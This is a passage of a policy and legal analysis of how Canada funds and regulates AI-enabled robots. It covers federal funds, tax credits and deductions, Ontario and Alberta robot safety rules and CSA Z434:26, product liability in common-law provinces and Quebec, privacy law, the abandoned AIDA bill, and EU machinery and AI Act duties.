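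The Compute Access Fund helps smaller companies pay for computing in Canada. Its value to a robotics company depends on how much computing the company needs. A company that trains a foundation model (a large AI model that can be adapted to many tasks) to control its robots may spend heavily on computing. A company that makes floor-cleaning machines with a well-tested navigation system needs much less, and a factory that buys a finished robot needs hardly any.

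This is the largest of the five funds, so the mix favours companies that spend mainly on computing over those that spend mainly on motors, sensors and test sites. The government later went further in Budget 2026, published on 5 November, by proposing financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity (NetNewsLedger, *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre*, 2026).

The $130 million for commercialization goes to programs at the three national AI institutes, in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal. The government wants the institutes to turn research into companies and give industry technical help. A robotics company could gain an adviser or a research partner, and a researcher with a promising robotic gripper might get help starting a company, but the institutes probably won't pay for a production line.

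### Tax measures

The strategy also points companies to two existing tax measures. Neither requires a company to win a competition or belong to a priority sector.

The first is the Scientific Research and Experimental Development (SR&ED) credit, which refunds part of what a company spends on research. Smaller Canadian-controlled companies can claim an enhanced rate of 35% and receive the credit in cash if they owe no tax, which makes it valuable to a robot maker that has no profits yet. In Budget 2025 the government raised the limit on yearly spending that earns this rate to $6 million, according to KPMG's *2025 Federal Budget Highlights* (2025). A company can therefore get at most $2.1 million a year at the enhanced rate.

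Budget 2026 would widen the credit further, at a cost of $930 million over five years. Deloitte's *2026 federal budget highlights* (2026) explains that companies could claim for tests and studies they need for regulatory approval, and for protecting some of the intellectual property they develop. A maker of surgical robots could benefit because it needs a regulator's permission to sell them. A maker of warehouse robots may not benefit if it tests them to meet a standard that customers expect, without needing a regulator's approval.

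Deloitte estimates that this expansion will eventually cost $235 million a year, about 5% of the SR&ED program's current cost. That implies the program now costs roughly $4.7 billion a year, about twice the combined total of the five funds.

The other measure, the Productivity Super-Deduction, lets a manufacturer deduct the full cost of production machinery from its taxable income in the first year, instead of over many years, as is usual. The total deduction is the same, but the manufacturer gets the tax savings sooner, which helps when it has just paid for a robot. According to BDO, another accounting firm, this applies to equipment that comes into use before 2030, after which the first-year share drops to 75% and then 55%.

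Carney announced a much larger version, the Productivity Mega Deduction, in September 2026. *The 'Productivity Mega Deduction' Really is Huge* (Canadian Shield Institute, 2026) reports that it would raise the share of capital assets eligible for faster deductions from about 15% to about 65%, by adding assets such as software, computer equipment and vehicles. *Canada Hopes to Attract Energy Investments With $36-Billion "Productivity Mega Deduction"* (Hislop, 2026) reports that the change would be permanent and cost the federal government $36 billion over five years.

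That is about 15 times the size of the five funds combined, though it covers the whole economy, including pipelines and aircraft. Factories already had a full first-year deduction for robots on the production line, so they mostly gain certainty that the deduction will last. Warehouses may gain more, because the existing deduction is for equipment that makes or processes goods, and a robot that only moves boxes probably doesn't qualify.

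Deloitte doubts that the deduction is enough. It argues that the benefits are uneven across industries and that Canada's higher tax rates still lead larger companies to earn their intellectual property profits in other countries. This is a fair concern for robotics, because a deduction for equipment rewards companies that buy robots, including foreign ones, more than it rewards a Canadian company whose main assets are its designs and software.

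Budget 2026 does include a tax break for that company's investors. Individuals who buy shares in a qualifying Canadian business, or earn them as employees, could pay no tax on up to $15 million in capital gains when they sell. They would have to hold the shares for at least three years, and the business and related companies could have no more than $100 million in assets when it issued them. Manufacturers are eligible, but farming and mining businesses aren't. A company that sells fruit-picking robots should qualify, but one that runs orchards with its own robots might not.

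In the strategy, the government promised to explore ways to get people to reinvest gains from successful tech companies in new AI startups. Budget 2026 would give investors in small businesses three years instead of one to reinvest their gains and defer the tax. This keeps the promise in a broader form, since the new company does not have to work on AI.

### Government purchasing and defence

The government also says it will use its Buy Canadian policy to act as a "strategic anchor customer" for growing Canadian AI companies. An anchor customer is a large early buyer whose orders bring in revenue and persuade others to buy. For a young robotics company, an order may be worth more than a loan of the same size, because the company doesn't have to repay the money and can cite the government as a customer.

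The strategy sets no purchasing target or budget for Canadian AI, including robots. *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed* (BetaKit, 2026) reports that the government's April economic update included a separate procurement program for small and medium-sized businesses. Budget 2026 then included $1 billion to adopt AI in the public service, according to *Federal budget includes spending to advance AI in public service* (Wilson, 2026). The strategy mainly plans to use AI in government to process applications faster and reduce paperwork, so software companies are likely to get most of this work.

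The military is a more promising customer. Budget 2026 includes a defence drone program, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils Budget 2026 to kickstart "investment supercycle"* (2026), and the government expects military spending to reach 4% of gross domestic product within the decade. That should help companies that make drones, and perhaps other uncrewed vehicles, more than a company whose robots paint furniture.

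A robotics company that wants to supply the military could also seek funding from the $357.7 million Regional Defence Investment Initiative. The program opened in southern Ontario in December 2025, and FedDev Ontario's *New Initiative to help accelerate business opportunities in Canada's defence sector* (2025) lists robotics as one of the region's strengths. The agency set aside nearly $200 million for defence, about half of it from its existing resources. But it paused applications on 1 May 2026, according to FedDev Ontario's *Regional Defence Investment Initiative in Southern Ontario*, a month before the government announced its preference for dual-use projects.

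### Awards since June 2026

Four weeks after the strategy came out, the federal government backed a $52.3 million upgrade at a Quebec steelmaker that had already spent $30 million on robotics, according to Digital Journal's *Ottawa backs a Quebec steelmaker's $52M automation bet* (2026). The timing doesn't show that this was an award under AI for All, because Ottawa was paying for factory upgrades long before the strategy and agencies usually take months to assess a project of this size.

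The regional AI awards made just before the strategy came under older programs, but they give an idea of what companies can expect. In December 2025, the southern Ontario agency gave over $19 million to 20 businesses and organizations, an average of about $950,000 (FedDev Ontario, *Twenty businesses and organizations across southern Ontario receive Government of Canada investment*, 2025). On 25 May 2026, ten days before the strategy, it announced nearly $16.5 million for 13 more in and around Toronto, an average of about $1.3 million (FedDev Ontario, *Government of Canada accelerates homegrown AI innovation across Greater Toronto Area*, 2026). Awards of this size can pay for a trial of a new robot at a few customers' sites, but not for a factory to make it.

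### An example: a robot maker and its customer

Suppose a Montreal company with 40 employees makes warehouse robots that use AI to navigate. It has $6 million in revenue and spends $3 million a year on research that qualifies for the SR&ED credit. A Quebec factory with $8 million in revenue wants to buy one of the robots to move goods between its production line and storeroom. The robot costs $400,000, including installation and connection to the factory's software.

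| Measure | Robot maker | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Regional AI funding | Up to half the cost of a project to demonstrate or sell its robots, to be repaid | Up to $200,000 toward the robot, to be repaid |
| LIFT | A loan to automate its own assembly work | A loan for the robot and its installation |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | Possible, if the government sees it as a promising AI company | No |
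| Compute Access Fund | Useful if it trains its own AI models | Little use |
| SR&ED credit | About $1.05 million a year | Only for research of its own |
| First-year deduction | For its own equipment | Up to $400,000, if the robot qualifies |
| Federal purchasing | Can compete for orders | No |

The robot maker's most dependable support is the SR&ED credit, which it could claim before AI for All existed. LIFT may help it more by lending to its customers than by lending to it directly, because a factory pays less interest if it buys from a qualified Canadian supplier.

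The factory has to repay everything it receives from the two funds, so its gain is much smaller than the amounts in the table. If a bank would charge 6.25%, a LIFT loan at 2.25% for the full price would save the factory about $16,000 in interest in the first year. At a tax rate of 20%, the first-year deduction would cut that year's tax bill by $80,000, but the factory would pay more tax in later years because it would have nothing left to deduct for the robot. The Quebec regional agency counts only costs from the date of the application, so the factory should apply for regional funding before it orders the robot.

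Small changes to this example can leave the factory with much less money. If its revenue were $4 million, it couldn't get a LIFT loan for robots. A $200,000 robot would cost less than the minimum loan for such equipment. If the factory were in Halifax, it would have to ask the regional agency for at least $1 million. A simple arm without AI would qualify for LIFT if the project were large enough, but not for regional AI funding. These limits most affect the smallest manufacturers, which are also the least likely to have robots already.

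## What does Canadian law already require of companies that make or use robots?

Canada has no general AI statute. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a "patchwork" of laws that apply to AI, including negligence, privacy and consumer protection law. A factory that installs a robot takes on legal duties, but hardly any of them mention AI. The most detailed rules for robots come from workplace safety law, and they apply mainly to the employer that uses the robot and much less to the company that made it.

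Provinces and territories regulate safety in most workplaces. The federal government does so only in federally regulated industries, such as banking, railways and interprovincial trucking. According to the trade publication OHS Insider, federal safety regulations do not expressly mention industrial robots, and only six provinces and territories have safety rules specifically for robots. Ontario is not one of them, so robots there fall under general rules for machinery.

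### Ontario's pre-start review

Under Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act, an employer must take every precaution reasonable in the circumstances to protect workers. *Industrial Establishments* (Government of Ontario, 1990), the regulation for factories and similar workplaces, sets more specific duties. For example, if an exposed moving part may endanger a worker, the machine must have a guard or other device that prevents access to it.

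Some equipment also needs a pre-start health and safety review, in which an engineer examines the plans or the equipment before anyone uses it. The owner, lessee or employer must arrange the review. The robot's maker and integrator do not have to, although a buyer can require them by contract to pay for it.

Suppose a packaging plant in Hamilton buys a robot arm that stacks boxes on pallets. A fence surrounds the arm, and a switch on the gate stops the robot when someone opens it. The plant would go through these steps:

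1. Check that the workplace is a factory. The Government of Ontario interprets the word broadly and includes warehouses that use machinery to move or store products.
2. Check whether the safeguards trigger a review. The gate switch does, and so would a light curtain, area scanner or safety mat that stops the robot. A fixed fence without a switch does not, and neither does an emergency stop button.
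3. Look for an exemption. The plant can skip the review if it has documents showing that the robot and its safeguards meet "current applicable standards", and that the installer followed those standards and the manufacturer's instructions.
4. If no exemption applies, hire an engineer licensed in Ontario. The engineer writes and seals a report on what the plant must do to comply with the guarding rules. Professional Engineers Ontario's *Pre-Start Health and Safety Review Guideline* (2022) explains how much diligence the profession's regulator expects.
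5. Take the measures in the report before starting the robot, and give a copy to the workplace's health and safety committee or representative. If the plant leaves out some measures, it must explain in writing what it has done to comply.

The plant must keep the report for as long as it keeps the robot.

A robot's safeguards, not the robot itself, trigger the review. The Government of Ontario's *Overview of Item 2* lists cobots as a possible trigger only if they are part of a work cell with electronic safeguards. A cobot that has no fence or scanner and relies on limits on its own force may therefore not need a review, even though it works closest to people.

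The employer must still comply with the guarding rules, which require a device that prevents access to dangerous moving parts. This is a problem for cobots because people are supposed to be able to reach them. The employer can argue that a slow, weak arm endangers nobody. It can also rely on a section that allows other methods if they protect workers at least as well and the employer notifies the safety committee and any union in writing.

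In Ontario, modifying a robot requires another pre-start health and safety review if the employer must also add or change safeguards to comply with the guarding rules. The Government of Ontario's *Guideline for pre-start health and safety reviews* distinguishes modification, which changes the equipment's design or installation parameters, from maintenance, which restores equipment to its original state.

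The guideline's examples of modifications involve a different part and different chemicals, but not software. By the same logic, a software update that makes an arm faster could need a review, because the arm may take longer to stop and its light curtain would then have to be further away. An update that only improves the arm's grip probably would not need one. A robot that keeps learning while it works is harder to fit into this scheme, because its modification doesn't happen on a single day.

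Sellers and suppliers have some duties too. Ontario requires approval of electrical products before anyone sells or uses them, so an imported robot needs a recognized certification mark or an inspection on site. A company that rents robots to workplaces must make sure the robots are in good condition and comply with safety law. Quebec's workplace safety act is broader and prohibits anyone from making, selling, leasing or installing unsafe equipment.

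### Provinces that cite old robot standards

Alberta's rule is simpler than Ontario's. The Government of Alberta's *Occupational Health and Safety Code* (2021) requires employers to ensure that industrial robot systems comply with CSA Z434, the Canadian robot safety standard, at every stage from design to maintenance. This makes a voluntary standard compulsory, but the edition the Code cites is 23 years old.

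| Province | Edition of CSA Z434 cited | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | "R2013", almost certainly the 2003 edition as reaffirmed in 2013 | Meeting it can exempt a robot from the pre-start review |
| Alberta | 2003, reaffirmed in 2008 | The employer must comply |
| British Columbia | 1994, or an American standard from 1992 | Robots must meet one of the two |

The British Columbia rule is in the safety regulation published by WorkSafeBC, the province's workplace safety agency. CSA Group, which writes the standard, lists *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1994) as withdrawn. A WorkSafeBC guideline partly addresses this by accepting the 2014 edition instead, according to a safety presentation by Moat (2023).

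The old editions matter most for cobots. CSA Group's *CAN CSA Z434 03*, the edition cited in Alberta, adapts material from a 1999 American standard, which was written before cobots were common. An Alberta employer who installs a cobot without a fence could meet the 2026 standard and still violate the wording of the Code. The province can approve an alternative that protects workers equally well, but the employer has to apply for it.

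In Ontario, a plant with a robot certified to the 2026 edition can't be sure that an inspector will accept the certificate. The plant would have a good argument for acceptance, because the regulation refers only to "current applicable standards" and the list of editions is in a guide, which is not law. Paying for the engineer's review is safer.

Alberta also regulates "teaching a robot". Only the worker who is teaching may enter the area the robot can reach, and that worker must have sole control of the robot and leave before it returns to automatic operation. The drafters presumably had in mind a technician programming a path with a handheld control. Read literally, the rule also applies to a worker who demonstrates a task to a robot that learns from examples, so two people could not demonstrate a task together within the robot's reach.

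### What CSA Z434:26 covers

The current edition of CSA Z434 is CSA Group's *Industrial robots, robot applications, and robot cells* (2026), which replaced the 2014 edition. It adopts both parts of the international standard ISO 10218:2025, with some changes for Canada. Part 1 is for companies that make robots. A factory that builds its own robot cell takes on the integrator's role under Part 2. The edition also has a Part 3 on end users' responsibilities, according to *New CSA Z434 Robot Standard*, a webinar summary from WSPS, an Ontario workplace safety association.

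Part 1 does not apply to robots made before it was published, so a factory doesn't have to replace an older robot arm to comply.

The standard applies to workplaces closed to the public. It excludes underwater, military, medical and consumer robots, aids for people with physical disabilities, and service robots in places open to the public. That leaves out much of what the better-known Canadian robotics companies make, including Cellula's submarines, Kinova's wheelchair arms and Avidbots' floor cleaners when they work in public buildings. When an arm is mounted on a mobile base, the standard covers the arm but not hazards from the base's movement.

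Other international standards fill some of these gaps. ISO 3691-4 covers mobile robots in warehouses and factories, and ISO 13482 covers personal care and service robots. Standards for humanoid robots are less developed. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, reports that ISO is still developing a standard for mobile robots that have to keep their balance.

### From hazard to safeguard

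The risk assessment follows ISO 12100, the general method for machinery. For the Hamilton plant, the integrator would first define the limits of the job: how heavy the boxes are, how fast the arm moves, who works nearby and how people might misuse the cell. It would then list what could hurt someone during each task, including cleaning and repairs. For each hazard, it would estimate how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed, how likely an accident is and whether a person could get out of the way.

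If the risk is too high, the integrator must first try to design out the hazard, then add safeguards, and rely on warnings and training only for the risk that remains. For example, a gripper that holds boxes by suction could drop one if the power fails. The integrator could choose a gripper that keeps its hold without power, build a fence strong enough to stop a falling box, and tell workers where not to stand. The integrator could not rely on a sign alone if a better gripper were practical.

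The integrator then repeats the assessment, because a safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, a colleague could close the gate while a worker is inside clearing a jam. The integrator might require someone to press a reset button outside the fence, with the whole cell in view, before the robot can restart. Finally, the integrator tests whether the safeguards work as planned.

The load also affects the risk. In an example from the standard's introduction, a small hot metal bolt is more harmful to handle than a large box of paper tissues.

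Much of the 2025 revision concerns robots' safety controls. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that ISO 10218-1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, such as emergency stops, up from a few in 2011. The requirements for these functions are in line with the current general safety-control standards, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). The revision also divides robots into two classes. Small, light, weak robots are in Class I and have fewer requirements, but most robots now in workplaces are in Class II, according to WSPS's *CSA Z434 robotics standard update*.

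### Working beside people

Buying a cobot is not enough to comply with the standard. The integrator also has to make the shared space safe, which it can do in several ways:

- With hand-guided control, a worker steers the arm directly.
- With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops as they approach.
- With power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but the force and pressure have to stay below set limits.

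WSPS reports that the new rules set contact limits for 29 areas of the body and explain how to measure force and pressure. The integrator must measure both with the actual tool and load, so changing the gripper can invalidate the results.

### Cybersecurity and learned behaviour

The new edition covers cybersecurity only where it affects robot safety, according to ANSI, the American standards body. That would include someone breaking into a controller to raise an arm's speed limit, but not someone stealing production data from it. WSPS expected the rules to cover secure access to controls, network separation and safe behaviour when a connection drops.

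The standard's preface and scope do not mention AI or behaviour learned from data. *ARC* similarly points out that ISO robot standards in general evaluate physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, not whether a robot can recognize the limits of its authority or handle an ambiguous instruction.

This gap is smaller than it may seem for a robot behind a fence. A separate safety control stops the arm when the gate opens, whatever movement the AI system has planned, so the integrator can show that the cell is safe without predicting everything the AI might do.

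The gap is more serious when a robot relies on AI for safety, for example by using a trained camera system to recognize a person and stop. Conventional safety methods estimate how often components fail and check software against a specification. But a trained system can miss a worker in unfamiliar clothing even when no component has failed and the software runs as designed.

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that use AI, lists other documents that deal with behaviour, including UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. An integrator could use them alongside Z434, with some adaptation. For example, ISO 21448 is for road vehicles, and TR 5469 is a technical report that gives guidance rather than requirements.

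### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

CSA Z434:26 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Alberta and British Columbia have made earlier editions binding by regulation. When a regulation names a particular edition, the legal duty does not normally change when CSA publishes a new one.

A buyer can make the 2026 edition binding by writing it into the purchase contract. If the robot cell doesn't comply, the buyer can then sue the integrator for breach of contract without proving that the integrator was careless. *Connected robots, connected risk* (MLT Aikins, 2026) adds that standards can influence insurance premiums and coverage decisions.

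Courts can use a standard as evidence of the standard of care, meaning the care expected of a reasonable company in the same position. A robot maker that ignored Z434 would have to explain why its approach was just as safe. Compliance helps a defendant, but a company that complies can still be found liable. In *Ryan v. Victoria* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held railway companies liable to a motorcyclist whose tire got caught in a gap beside their tracks, even though the gap met federal rules.

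An Alberta employer that follows only the 2003 edition could therefore satisfy a safety inspector and still lose a negligence case if a safeguard that has since become standard practice would have prevented the injury. Conversely, breaking a safety regulation is evidence of negligence but does not prove it.

### Negligence outside Quebec

A worker hurt by a robot usually receives workers' compensation and can't sue the employer. The robot's maker has less protection. Ontario's compensation law also bars lawsuits against many other employers, but not against a company that supplied machinery without workers to operate it. A worker in the Hamilton plant could therefore collect compensation or sue the company that supplied the arm. Visitors and others outside the compensation system can also sue the factory.

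In the common-law provinces, which are all except Quebec, the injured person generally has to prove that a company was careless and that this caused the injury. Claims about products take a few forms:

- **Design.** The maker chose an unsafe design when a safer one was reasonably available, such as a gripper that drops its load in a power failure.
- **Manufacture.** The design was sound, but this particular robot left the plant with a defect, such as a badly fitted brake.
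- **Failure to warn.** The maker did not tell users about a danger that it knew or should have known about.

The duty to warn continues after the sale. In *Rivtow Marine v. Washington Iron Works* (1974), the maker and the distributor of a logging crane knew it was prone to dangerous cracks but did not warn the company using it. The Supreme Court made them pay for the extra income the company lost because it had to stop for repairs in its busy season. If customers tell a robot maker that its arms sometimes restart unexpectedly, the maker has the same kind of duty to warn its other customers.

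An integrator can be negligent in how it lays out a cell or sets the arm's speed, and a factory can be negligent if it switches off a safeguard. When several companies are at fault in Ontario, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost. This helps the injured person if a small integrator has no money, but it can be expensive for a large maker that was only slightly at fault.

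### Safety defects in Quebec

Quebec's Civil Code is more favourable to the injured person. Under article 1468, manufacturers, importers, distributors and other suppliers must compensate people other than the buyer for injuries caused by a safety defect. Under article 1469, a product has a safety defect if it does not offer the safety that a person is normally entitled to expect, for example because of its design or manufacture, or a lack of adequate warnings. The injured person has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the company was careless.

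The manufacturer has two main defences under article 1473. It can prove that the victim knew or could have known of the defect, or could have foreseen the injury. Or it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of knowledge when it supplied the product, and that it gave proper warning once it learned of the defect.

Article 1465 applies to the factory. It requires whoever has custody of a thing to compensate people for injuries caused by its "autonomous act", unless the custodian proves that it was not at fault. The phrase refers to harm that a thing causes without a person directly controlling it, which fits many robot accidents, though it has nothing to do with AI. Workers' compensation still limits what an employee can claim.

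The buyer has separate rights under the contract of sale. In *ABB v. Domtar* (2007), a Quebec paper company bought an industrial boiler with a hidden defect. The Supreme Court treated the manufacturer as having known about the defect and refused to let it rely on a clause that limited its liability. Such a clause may not protect a robot maker that sells in Quebec from claims over hidden defects.

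### Why updates and learning make fault hard to prove

Suppose a robot that learned its movements from recorded examples hits a technician three days after a software update. The technician has to find out which version was running, what the robot's sensors recorded, and whether the old version would have done the same thing. The maker probably has most of this evidence, but a court can order it to hand over only the records it kept.

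Several companies may also have affected the robot's behaviour. One built the arm, another trained the AI, an integrator set the limits, and the factory may have added its own training examples. Each can blame the others, and a failure that depends on a rare combination of lighting, clothing and position may be impossible to reproduce.

The technician still has a case, because a judge can infer negligence from the circumstances without a full explanation of how the AI went wrong. It may be easier to prove that the integrator should have limited the arm's speed than to prove a fault in the training data. The maker would also have to explain what tests it ran before releasing the update.

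In Quebec the technician would not need to prove that the maker trained or tested the robot carelessly, but the defence about the state of knowledge could matter a great deal. The maker could argue that no test available at the time would have revealed this movement. The technician could answer that the industry already knew trained systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, so the real defect was the lack of an independent safeguard. The technician's argument seems stronger when such a safeguard was available.

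Companies are unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the machine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved a refund and does not bind the courts, but the same reasoning would probably apply to robots.

Martin-Bariteau argued in *Regulating Autonomous Systems in Canada* (2023) that existing principles of tort, contract and privacy law can deal with many of the problems AI raises, but that some need new legislation, including proper liability schemes and transparency rules. For example, when a robot injures someone, the law already identifies companies that may have to pay, but it gives the injured person little help in finding out what went wrong.

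### Robots in homes and hospitals

The Canada Consumer Product Safety Act covers robot vacuums and lawnmowers. Makers and importers may not sell a product that is a danger to human health or safety. They must notify Health Canada within two days of learning about a serious incident, including some near misses, and send a written report within ten days. Health Canada can order a recall, but makers generally don't need its approval before selling a product.

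The federal Medical Devices Regulations put medical devices, including robots, into four classes by risk, and the manufacturer needs a licence for each device in Classes II to IV. Surgical robots need a licence because instruments that enter the body through surgery are in at least Class II. The manufacturer must show that the software performs as intended, and must get its licence amended before making a significant change to a Class III or IV device.

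Canadian law deals most directly with learned behaviour in its rules for medical devices. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on devices that use machine learning lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes, including how it will test them. Once Health Canada authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without reapplying each time. Industrial robot makers have no equivalent process, so they can change their software more freely but have no regulator's approval to cite after an accident.

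### Robots on roads and sidewalks

Canada splits responsibility for self-driving vehicles between the federal government and the provinces. The federal Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires companies that make or import vehicles to meet national safety standards and give notice of safety defects. Provinces decide who may drive and which vehicles may use their roads.

Provinces regulate automated vehicles differently. Ontario has allowed tests of them since 2016 and opened a ten-year pilot program for automated trucks in August 2025. British Columbia banned vehicles with higher levels of automation from its roads in April 2024. So a Canadian company such as Waabi can't assume that permission to operate a truck in one province will be valid in another.

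Sidewalk robots also face local rules. Toronto's city council voted in December 2021 to ban them from sidewalks and bike lanes, after a company began delivering food with small robots. A robot that meets every relevant technical standard can still be illegal on a particular street, so a delivery company has to check provincial traffic law and local bylaws before it starts.

### Robots with cameras

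Many robots film their surroundings to navigate, and a recording of an identifiable person is personal information. The federal privacy law, PIPEDA, applies to businesses in most provinces when they collect it during commercial activity. They generally need consent and an appropriate purpose, and must keep the recordings secure. A shop whose cleaning robot films customers should therefore tell them, keep only the footage it needs, and check whether the robot's maker also receives the footage.

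British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec have their own privacy laws for businesses, and foreign robot makers may have to obey them too. Chambers reports that in a 2026 case about the facial recognition company Clearview AI, British Columbia's Court of Appeal supported applying the province's law to a foreign company with a real and substantial connection to the province.

Quebec has some of the strictest privacy rules. A company must notify the province's privacy regulator before it uses biometric data, such as a face scan, to confirm someone's identity. It must also tell people when it uses their personal information to make a fully automated decision about them. This could apply to a security robot that decides by itself whom to let into a building, but not to one that only steers around people. The regulator can impose penalties of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is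 higher. The federal privacy commissioner can investigate and recommend changes but can't fine companies under PIPEDA, which the government has promised to modernize.

Factory workers have less privacy protection in some provinces than in others. PIPEDA covers employees only in federally regulated businesses, and Ontario has no general privacy law for other private-sector workers. An Ontario employer with at least 25 employees must have a written policy on whether and how it monitors them electronically. If a robot's camera records how fast people work, the policy should say so, but the requirement does not stop the employer from recording this.

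## What would AI-specific duties for robots look like?

A robot maker can plan for a legal duty if it can work out whether the duty applies, what it requires and what the penalty is for failing to comply. AIDA, the Canadian bill that never became law, and the product law of the European Union (EU) both show what AI duties look like at that level of detail. Canadian companies have to follow the EU law when they sell robots there.

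### Canada's abandoned AI bill

The federal government introduced AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Most of AIDA's duties were for companies that build or run a "high-impact system". The bill left the definition of that term to later regulations, so a robot maker could not tell whether the duties would apply.

In a March 2023 companion document, the innovation department listed factors it would consider, including how severe the harm could be, how widely companies used the system and whether other laws already dealt with the risk. One of its examples was AI that makes safety-critical decisions from sensor data, such as a self-driving system. Under that approach, a robot that works beside people might have qualified, although its maker could have argued that workplace safety law already covered the risk.

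In November 2023, François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, proposed amendments that would have replaced this open test with seven classes of use, and the sensor example was not one of them.

| Proposed class of use | A robot that might fall into it |
|---|---|
| Decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal | One whose data on workers' speed helps decide whom to dismiss |
| Decisions about who gets a service, and at what price or priority | Hardly any |
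| Identifying people by biometric data without their consent, or assessing their behaviour or state of mind | A security robot that recognizes faces, or a cobot that judges whether a worker is tired |
| Moderating or ranking online content | None |
| Health care and emergency services, except medical devices | Possibly a hospital delivery robot |
| Decisions by courts and tribunals | None |
| Helping police use their powers | A police robot that identifies suspects |

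An ordinary factory robot would not have fallen into any class. A robot arm that stacks boxes makes no decisions about anyone's job, identity or rights, even if it uses AI and could injure someone. The cabinet could have added classes later. The amendments also included separate duties for general-purpose AI, and those duties might have applied to a foundation model for robots.

A company with a high-impact system would have had to assess the harm and bias the system could cause, reduce those risks and test whether the measures worked. It would also have had to make human oversight possible, keep records, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. Much of this resembles the risk assessment that an integrator already does under CSA Z434. The main additions would have been the duties to address bias and those that continued after the sale.

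A company that broke these rules could have been fined up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. For the most serious offences, the fine could have reached $25 million or 5%, and individuals could have gone to prison. One of those offences applied to any AI system, high-impact or not. A company would have committed it by supplying a system that it knew was likely to cause serious harm, or by not caring whether it would, if the harm then happened. A reckless maker of AI-guided factory robots could therefore have committed a crime under AIDA even if none of the act's day-to-day duties applied to it.

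Bill C-27 died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. No equivalent is coming in the near term, according to *Canada's 'AI for All' strategy chooses flexibility over rules* (Durell, Emery and colleagues, 2026).

### What counts as safety

The law professor Kristen Thomasen argues in *Safety in Artificial Intelligence & Robotics Governance in Canada* (2023) that Canadian lawmakers often make safety a goal of AI and robot policy without explaining what they mean by it. Deciding which machines are safe enough, and for whom, involves value judgments that usually go unstated. Thomasen wants lawmakers to state whether a rule has a narrow aim, such as preventing collisions, or a broader one, such as helping communities respond to harm.

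She draws on writers who want to abolish prisons and policing, and she objects most strongly to state agencies that cite public safety to justify technology that makes some people less safe. She doesn't expect every rule to deal with every kind of harm.

Her criticism matters more for police drones and security robots than for a robot arm behind a fence, where safety mostly means preventing collisions. But it applies in factories and warehouses too. A robot that never touches anyone can still bring shelves to a worker so quickly that the worker injures their back. AIDA would have missed harm to communities, because it defined harm as something that happens to an individual, such as an injury or a financial loss.

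European machinery law uses a somewhat broader idea of safety. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires designers to take account of workers' fatigue and psychological stress, and of the need to avoid letting the machine set the pace of work. When a robot is meant to learn and act with some autonomy, designers must also, where relevant, make it tell its operators what it is about to do in a way they understand.

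### How the EU classifies a robot's AI

The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out a test for AI in products, with two conditions that must both be met. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. Second, those laws must require an outside body to assess the product.

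In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The old definition of a safety component was so unclear that it risked making too many systems high-risk, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). AI now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) lists an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people as examples.

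The part of the definition about failure is harder to apply. In the European Commission's example, AI that helps a gas appliance burn fuel efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion. Similarly, AI that chooses a robot's route to save time would probably be a safety component if a bad choice could send the robot into a worker, unless a separate scanner would reliably stop the robot first.

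The amendments also moved most of the duties for AI in machines out of the AI Act. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, records, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Some of Europe's AI duties for robots are therefore also undefined beyond their topics and deadline.

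MLT Aikins warned in March 2026 that the AI Act can apply to companies outside the EU if their systems affect people there. Since the July change, Canadian robot makers have had more reason to study the Machinery Regulation, which covers machines sold in the EU wherever they come from.

These are the main dates as of December 2026. Most come from the official text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page:

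| Date | What changes for robots |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery moves out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for AI in certain sensitive uses, such as evaluating workers |
| 11 December 2027 | The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, begin |
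| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in other regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply |

A robot that rates workers' performance could therefore come under the AI Act's full high-risk rules in 2027, even though machinery has moved. It is also one of the few factory robots that AIDA might have covered.

### When an outside body must assess the robot

Most machine makers can assess their own products under the Machinery Regulation, but a notified body must assess any safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A notified body is a testing organization that an EU country has designated for this work, and it assesses only those systems. Makers of some other products, such as certain saws and presses, can avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, which are European standards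 that count as evidence of compliance, but makers of self-evolving safety systems do not have that option.

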